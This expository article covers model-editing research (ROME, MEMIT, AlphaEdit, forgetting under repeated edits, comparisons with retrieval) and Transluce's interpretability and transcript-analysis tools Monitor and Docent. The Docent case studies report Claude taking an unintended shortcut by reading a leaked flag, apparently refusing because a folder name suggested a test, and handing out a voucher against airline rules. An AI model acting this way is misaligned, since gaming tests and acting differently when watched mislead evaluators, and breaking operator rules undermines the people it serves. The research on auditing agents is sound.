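In the 2023 tests, MEMIT inserted 10,000 facts in one batch. Someone maintaining a model would have to edit it again whenever facts changed. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) tested repeated editing by inserting CounterFact statements one at a time.

With ROME, nearly every edit succeeded until the model suddenly broke, sometimes after 100 edits and sometimes after closer to 1,000. Before that point, the model gradually lost earlier edits and got worse at ordinary tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Afterwards, it had lost almost all the earlier edits and could no longer do the tasks, and further editing could not repair it.

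A single edit caused each collapse. Gupta and colleagues called these "disabling edits" and found that they broke the model even when applied to a fresh copy. Disabling edits changed the weights about 400 times as much as a normal edit. At least part of the problem was a bug in ROME's code, which computed keys inconsistently. Gupta and Anumanchipalli fixed it in *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), and the corrected version preserved GPT-J's performance on other tasks over long runs of edits.

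MEMIT held up better than ROME. It lost roughly a third as many earlier edits, and no single edit could disable a previously unedited model. But when Gupta and colleagues used it to edit GPT-J one fact at a time, the model still broke down after about 1,400 edits, far fewer than the 10,000 it had taken in one batch. They attribute this to the edited layers drifting away from their original weights until the rest of the network can no longer use their output. The formula also does little to protect earlier edits, because *C*₀ comes from general text and not from the facts inserted in previous rounds.

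Fang, Jiang and colleagues tried to fix this with *AlphaEdit* (2024), presented at ICLR 2025. The method lets an update respond only to directions that the old keys hardly use. If *P* is the matrix that projects onto those directions, then Δ*PK*₀ = 0, so (*W* + Δ*P*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀ and the old outputs stay the same. For example, if all the old keys lie along the first axis, AlphaEdit can change the output for (1,1) only through its second component, which leaves the output for (1,0) unchanged. The method also penalises changes to the outputs for facts edited in earlier rounds.

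Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in successive batches of 100:

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 (8B) | Unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J (6B) | Unedited | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |

AlphaEdit was a clear improvement, especially on LLaMA3, which kept its scores on six general language tasks through 3,000 edits. But specificity still fell by more than 20 points, a large drop for a method with a proof that it preserves old knowledge. The proof covers only the sample of keys used to build *P*. It also holds only approximately, because real keys have at least a small component in every direction and the researchers had to choose a cut-off for treating a direction as unused.

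Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these three scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. By 5,000 edits, efficacy had fallen to between 48% and 50% on all four models they tested, again no better than chance. GPT-J's efficacy was back at 97.8% by 10,000 edits, but they could not say whether this recovery was real. LLaMA3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1, and the model also got worse at distinguishing which requests to refuse.

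MEMIT transferred well to a Qwen2.5 model (99.8% efficacy) but not to Gemma-2 (45.3%). Gemma-2 rescales each MLP module's output before adding it to the running total, which probably breaks an assumption behind the edit. After 2,000 edits, even models with excellent scores produced incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the editing or a fault in the released code caused this.

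Other researchers have reported longer runs. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) reports that RLEdit, an editor that, like MEND, uses a second network, stays stable beyond 10,000 zsRE facts. But according to *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026), editors of this type typically generalize poorly and need retraining for each new fact.

### Testing with ordinary questions

An edited model can get excellent scores and still write incoherent text, because the usual tests don't require it to write a full answer unaided. To examine how much this matters, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets, and used editing to correct a model's wrong answers. Six editing methods averaged 38.5% on a LLaMA-2 chat model, whereas standard editing tests gave about 96%.

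Most of the difference came from two features of the standard tests. One is teacher forcing, in which the program feeds the model the correct answer token by token. If the model gets the first word of a name wrong, it still receives the right first word before it predicts the second, so one mistake doesn't lead to others. The tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, an edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name, which a test that stops after three words misses.

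In a controlled comparison on LLaMA-3, letting the model stop generating text on its own lowered MEMIT's score from 88.6% to 46.1%. Under fully realistic conditions, single MEMIT edits succeeded on 55.2% of QAEdit questions with LLaMA-2 and 64.9% with LLaMA-3. Corrected ROME did slightly better, at 58.5% and 69.1%.

After 1,000 edits made one at a time, ROME and MEMIT both scored 0.2% or less on every model. A form of fine-tuning averaged 40.5% but seriously damaged unrelated knowledge. MEMIT worked best when it made all 1,000 edits at once, as its design would suggest, but no method at any batch size reached 30% on 1,000 edits to LLaMA-3.

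### Editing compared with retrieval and fine-tuning

At the end of the MEMIT paper, Meng and his co-authors asked whether methods based on interpretability might become a common alternative to fine-tuning. Such methods haven't become common for keeping a model's facts current. Their strongest competitor is retrieval, in which a program looks up relevant text in an external store and adds it to the prompt. Updating a fact then means replacing a document, without changing the model's weights.

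*Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) compared knowledge editing, retrieval and continual fine-tuning on 506,035 questions drawn from about five months of real changes to Wikidata. Editing methods did not scale well to that volume. Retrieval could do better, and so could continual fine-tuning when combined with model merging, which averages the weights of different versions of a model.

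Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, reached a stronger conclusion. In their tests, a simple retrieval system beat every weight-editing method under every condition, and weight editing consistently damaged the models' core abilities. Their geometric explanation is that a model's activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, so a small edit can be enormous relative to the normal signal in a low-variance direction. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to a LLaMA-3.1 model, the largest relative changes were in the low-variance directions. The theory doesn't show that those directions carry anything important, so the measured loss of ability is better evidence that editing harms the model.

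*Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026) cites reassessments in which carefully configured fine-tuning did better than earlier papers had reported. The MEMIT paper's fine-tuning baseline changed only one layer, so its poor result is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general.

Both alternatives have problems. Retrieval requires more computation for each answer and is weaker on questions that require several steps. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) adds that retrieval systems have trouble with outdated documents and that repeated fine-tuning tends to erase older knowledge.

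Much of the recent work called "knowledge editing" no longer changes individual facts in the weights. In *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train a system to choose what goes into the prompt, an approach that also works for models whose weights are private. In *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) train a model once to reason with edited facts, then supply those facts by retrieval.

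Research on MEMIT's own approach also continues, including in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, from November 2026, which treats retrieval as a different problem because it leaves the weights unchanged. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that direct editing has one practical advantage, which is that an edited model takes no more computation to run than the original. On the MEMIT project page, Meng and colleagues point to *Unified Concept Editing*, which adapts ROME and MEMIT from language models to diffusion models, a type of image generator.

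## Work at Transluce since 2024

For ROME and MEMIT, people decided which parts of a model to examine and designed an experiment for each question. The founders of Transluce wanted AI systems to do much of this work, because current models are too large for people to inspect by hand. The nonprofit lab launched on 23 October 2024 with a founders' letter and a set of tools, some of which Meng helped build.

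### The lab and its funding

In the letter, Transluce argues that AI companies should not be the main judges of whether their own systems are safe, because they have a commercial interest in the answer. Outsiders therefore need tools they can run and check themselves. The lab planned to start with models whose weights are public, so that anyone could test its analyses, and then bring the same methods to AI companies and governments.

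The foundations Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures have supported the lab, according to Transluce's *Our Purpose*. Much of its money also comes from people who work in the industry it examines. In 2025, Anthropic employees provided 32% of its revenue and OpenAI employees 6%, all as unrestricted personal donations, according to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November 2026. The companies themselves gave nothing, and as of that date the lab had done no paid evaluations.

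Under the policy, Transluce refuses money that would give a funder editorial control, and people with a significant financial interest in an AI developer can't evaluate that developer's systems. These rules limit direct influence, but more than a third of the lab's income came from staff at two companies whose models it studies. All the Docent case studies described below involve a model from one of the two.

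Transluce's publication list, *Research*, had 29 entries by November 2026. The lab now also investigates incidents, such as AI agents targeting US and Canadian government websites, and trains specialised models to study other models. The list doesn't name authors, so it doesn't show which of these projects involved Meng.

### Meng's position

Meng was working with Transluce by the time it launched. He is the third of six authors on *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a technical report the lab released on its launch day.

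Meng's title is harder to establish. "Researcher" is the safest description, because neither the founders' letter nor the MATS listings support calling him a co-founder. Only "Jacob and Sarah" signed the letter, meaning Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists both as co-founders, with Steinhardt as chief executive and Schwettmann as chief scientist. It gives another researcher at the lab, Neil Chowdhury, the title "Founding Team".

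The most recent firm evidence that Meng worked at Transluce is the report on Docent, published on 24 March 2025. He was its first author and had a Transluce email address. It is unclear whether he still worked there in late 2026. His personal site does not explain why he moved from Ember Labs to Transluce.

### A description for every neuron

The launch-day report was about neurons, meaning the individual numbers that an MLP module computes between its two matrices. ROME treats the whole vector of these numbers as a key, so Meng and Bau didn't need to know what each one responded to. Choi and colleagues wanted a short description in plain English of each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with public weights.

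Their program describes a neuron as follows:

1. **Collect examples.** The program runs chats and web pages through the model and saves the passages on which the neuron's activation is highest. It makes a separate collection for the most negative activations, because a neuron may respond to different things in each direction.
2. **Propose descriptions.** A language model called the explainer reads 10 to 20 of the passages, with the most strongly activating words marked, and writes a description. It does this 25 times with varying sets of passages.
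3. **Score the descriptions.** A second language model, the simulator, sees a description and a new passage and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. The test uses 20 passages that strongly activate the neuron and five random ones, which lower the scores of vague descriptions.
4. **Keep the best.** The description with the highest score goes into the database.

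Generating many candidates matters because the explainer often misses the pattern. It produced these five, shortened here, for one neuron in the model's last layer:

| Proposed description | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
| Certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
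| Technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |

The third proposal is an understandable mistake. Words like "stable" do activate the neuron, but because of their spelling and not their meaning.

The team also described a sample of neurons by hand. The automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. This comparison probably favours the automatic descriptions, because the program had picked each one for its high score. The method cost about 4.6 cents per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for the whole model.

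The examples come from the extremes of a neuron's range, so a description can miss what the neuron does at more ordinary activation levels. Choi and colleagues sometimes found that the behaviour they wanted to understand depended on those lower activations.

### Monitor

On the same day, Transluce released Monitor, an interface that uses these descriptions. When a user chats with the Llama model, Monitor lists neurons that were unusually active during the conversation and their descriptions. The user can also steer the model by changing the activations of a group of related neurons, such as those linked to a misleading cue in the prompt.

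In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), Dasdan, Shah and colleagues used Monitor's source code to work out how it chooses which neurons to show. Monitor compares each activation with the neuron's usual range and keeps only activations in the highest or lowest 0.001%. It then drops neurons whose descriptions the system doesn't flag as interesting and ranks the rest by how extreme their activations were.

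The list is still long, because a single extreme activation anywhere in the conversation is enough to include a neuron. In the study, each prompt produced between 35,416 and 80,809 entries, or 8% to 18% of the model's neurons. Monitor therefore also groups neurons with similar descriptions. A language model shortens the descriptions, a second program converts them to vectors and groups nearby vectors, and the language model then writes a title for each group. The average prompt still produced 575 groups.

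Dasdan and colleagues gave Monitor 54 moral questions, including 31 versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Neurons with descriptions related to ethics made up about 5% of Monitor's list of neurons for both the trolley problems and the other questions. The highest-ranked of these neurons was typically third on the list for the trolley problems and ninth for the other questions. Some of the other neurons near the top had descriptions related to the setting, such as the mechanism for diverting the trolley.

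The list can't show that the model was thinking about levers more than about ethics. A description summarises what usually activates a neuron, and Dasdan and colleagues did not check whether the descriptions were accurate for their prompts. A neuron's high position on the list also doesn't mean that it affected the answer. Some differences between prompts may be due to chance, because the service became unstable under heavy automated use and left them with only one usable reply per prompt in each view.

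Testing whether a neuron affects an answer requires an intervention, as in causal tracing. A later Transluce study, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), combined the neuron descriptions with such interventions, although Meng was not an author. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The researchers found 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer and sorted 23 with especially meaningful descriptions into six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing the "state" group did not change the model's top answer, so a plausible description did not always indicate influence.

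They then tested one neuron, described as responding to the word "is" in connection with state capitals, on 50 questions of this kind. They could make the model give the state instead of the capital in most cases by rescaling the neuron's activation.

The study also supports the decision to describe neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers prefer sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to re-express a model's activations as features that are easier to interpret. In the study, explanations built from neurons worked as well as equally small ones built from autoencoder features. But a reasonably complete explanation still involved too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

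### Docent

Monitor needs access to a model's activations, so outsiders can't use it on models such as GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI keeps private. Docent, which Meng and colleagues presented in March 2025, needs only text. It analyses the work of AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a command line. The software that gives the model instructions and runs its tools is called the scaffold. An agent's transcript contains all its messages, tool calls and results.

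Developers usually test agents on a benchmark and report the share of tasks solved. This number doesn't show why an agent failed, or whether it succeeded in the intended way. The transcripts often do, but a single one can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, as Transluce pointed out when announcing Docent on LessWrong. A benchmark of 100 tasks, each run ten times, produces a thousand transcripts.

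Docent had four main functions at its release:

- **Summarizing.** A language model lists the main steps in a transcript and notes mistakes, surprises and important progress. Clicking on a step opens that part of the transcript.
- **Searching.** The user describes a behaviour in ordinary language, such as an agent trying and failing to connect to the internet, and a language model looks for it in every transcript.
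- **Clustering.** For each match, Docent writes a short text about how the transcript fits the query. A large language model proposes categories for these texts and a smaller one assigns each text to a category. Docent then adjusts the categories so that they overlap as little as possible and cover all the matches.
- **Intervening.** Docent saves snapshots of the virtual machine an agent is using. The user can go back to an earlier point, change a message, a piece of code or a tool's output, and run the agent again from there.

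The last function resembles causal tracing, applied to a transcript instead of a network.

### What Docent found in four benchmarks

The most detailed case study in the Docent report is on InterCode, a set of beginner-level hacking exercises in which the agent must find hidden text called a flag. GPT-4o's success rate was 68.6% over 79 tasks, with five attempts at each. Meng and colleagues asked Docent to cluster the reasons the agent got stuck and noticed that the agent often tried to use software that wasn't installed. They then clustered the missing tools to see which to add. After they updated the scaffold, GPT-4o's success rate was 78%.

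Transluce installed 14 packages and turned on network access, which at least one of the tasks required. It attributes the improvement to "simply adding those packages", but it did not test the two changes separately, so the packages may account for only part of the gain. Either way, the original score had understated what GPT-4o could do, which matters because people use such tests to judge whether a model could help with cyberattacks.

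GPT-4o still failed eleven tasks in all five attempts. The team examined them by hand and found four to be broken. One required identifying the owner of an internet address that had changed hands since somebody wrote the task. Another had a mistake in its answer key.

The team tried interventions on the other seven tasks, and the agent then solved five. In one, it had found a file named "hidden" but hadn't opened it, and it solved the task after a reminder to look. In another, it kept writing code that relied on variables from earlier steps, although the instructions said these would not persist. It solved that task after the team corrected its code three times. A third required two hints, one of which the team found by searching the web. These successes help show where the agent goes wrong, but an agent that needs someone to rewrite its code or tell it where to look can't really do the task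 on its own.

In Cybench, a harder set of hacking exercises, the team used Docent to search for cases in which the agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had used an unintended shortcut. They found that Claude had passed a task that was meant to require an attack on a blogging service by reading the flag in a setup file left in the test environment by mistake. When the team hid the flag from Claude, it failed all ten attempts.

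The AgentHarm benchmark tests whether agents will assist with harmful requests. Claude had refused to plagiarise a short story after an error message showed it a folder named "harmful_tools". When the team renamed the folder "tools", Claude no longer refused. This suggests that Claude had refused because the folder name hinted that it was being tested, which would make the benchmark's refusal rate misleading. But this is one example, and an agent's behaviour can vary between identical runs.

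Other searches turned up unexpected behaviour. On τ-bench, a customer service test, Claude twice gave an airline customer a $100 voucher against the rules, once as a gesture of condolence. In InterCode, a search for irrelevant activity returned ten cases in which GPT-4o got stuck and wrote gibberish, including a passage about "chestnut facts".

### Comparing two coding models

Transluce used a newer version of Docent in *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent*, published on 11 February 2026 and signed "The Docent Team". Terminal-Bench tests how well models carry out complex tasks through a command line. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex had scored 36.9% on the official leaderboard, below the 43.4% of its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex. When Transluce ran the benchmark itself, the gap was larger, at 11.4 points.

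In this version, the user types a question, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, turns it into a script that the user can read and edit before running it. To compare GPT-5 Codex with GPT-5.1 Codex, the team first paired each failed run with a successful run by the other model on the same task, which gave more than 100 pairs. They then used a language model to explain each failure and looked for patterns across tasks. GPT-5 Codex tended to make engineering mistakes, such as corrupting files, while GPT-5.1 Codex tended to run out of time during slow operations, such as training a model or cracking a password.

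The team then checked this explanation against the data. GPT-5.1 Codex had timed out in 49% of runs and GPT-5 Codex in 29%, and the benchmark's instructions never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model timed out, GPT-5.1 Codex scored 7 points higher. Time limits therefore probably explain its lower overall score. The 7-point lead is weak evidence for this, though, because the comparison excludes tasks where either model timed out, and GPT-5.1 Codex might have failed those even with more time.

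Docent has also become a tool for improving agents. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* suggests using it to refine an agent's instructions and compare versions of a model during training, as well as to build better benchmarks.

### Errors by the model that reads the transcripts

The main objection to Docent is that it relies on a language model to judge what other language models have done, and that model also makes mistakes. Meng and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that Docent's summaries "often contain false positives", or reports of problems that aren't there. They wanted to add automatic checks and suggested building a benchmark of known problems in transcripts to measure what share of the problems Docent reports are real and what share of the real problems Docent finds.

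The best results in the case studies don't depend much on the judge's accuracy, because the team had other evidence for them. Docent's output suggested that missing tools were holding GPT-4o back, and the score rose after the team changed the scaffold. In Cybench, the evidence was that Claude failed ten times without the leaked flag, and in Terminal-Bench it was a count of timeouts. If a suggestion had been wrong, the team would have lost some time before a test ruled it out. Findings that rest only on the model's reading, such as the number of transcripts in a cluster, are less trustworthy.

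Transluce has since made the reading easier to check. An investigation can now be run as an analysis plan, a sequence of steps that shows each step's inputs, prompts and outputs, according to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*. Some steps are database queries, which return the same result every time. In the others, a language model reads the query results. For example, one step might check whether the agent in each transcript tried to open files that don't exist, and the next might group the cases by cause. Someone who doubts the conclusion can see which parts depended on a language model and what it was asked to do.

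Transluce's *Docent Agent* describes an agent that carries out a whole investigation from a single request and writes reports that cite every run behind each claim. These citations are a good safeguard against false positives, because a person can open the cited runs and check the claim. They help much less with problems the agent missed, since the report has no citations for those. To estimate how many it missed, someone would still have to read a sample of the transcripts in which it found nothing.
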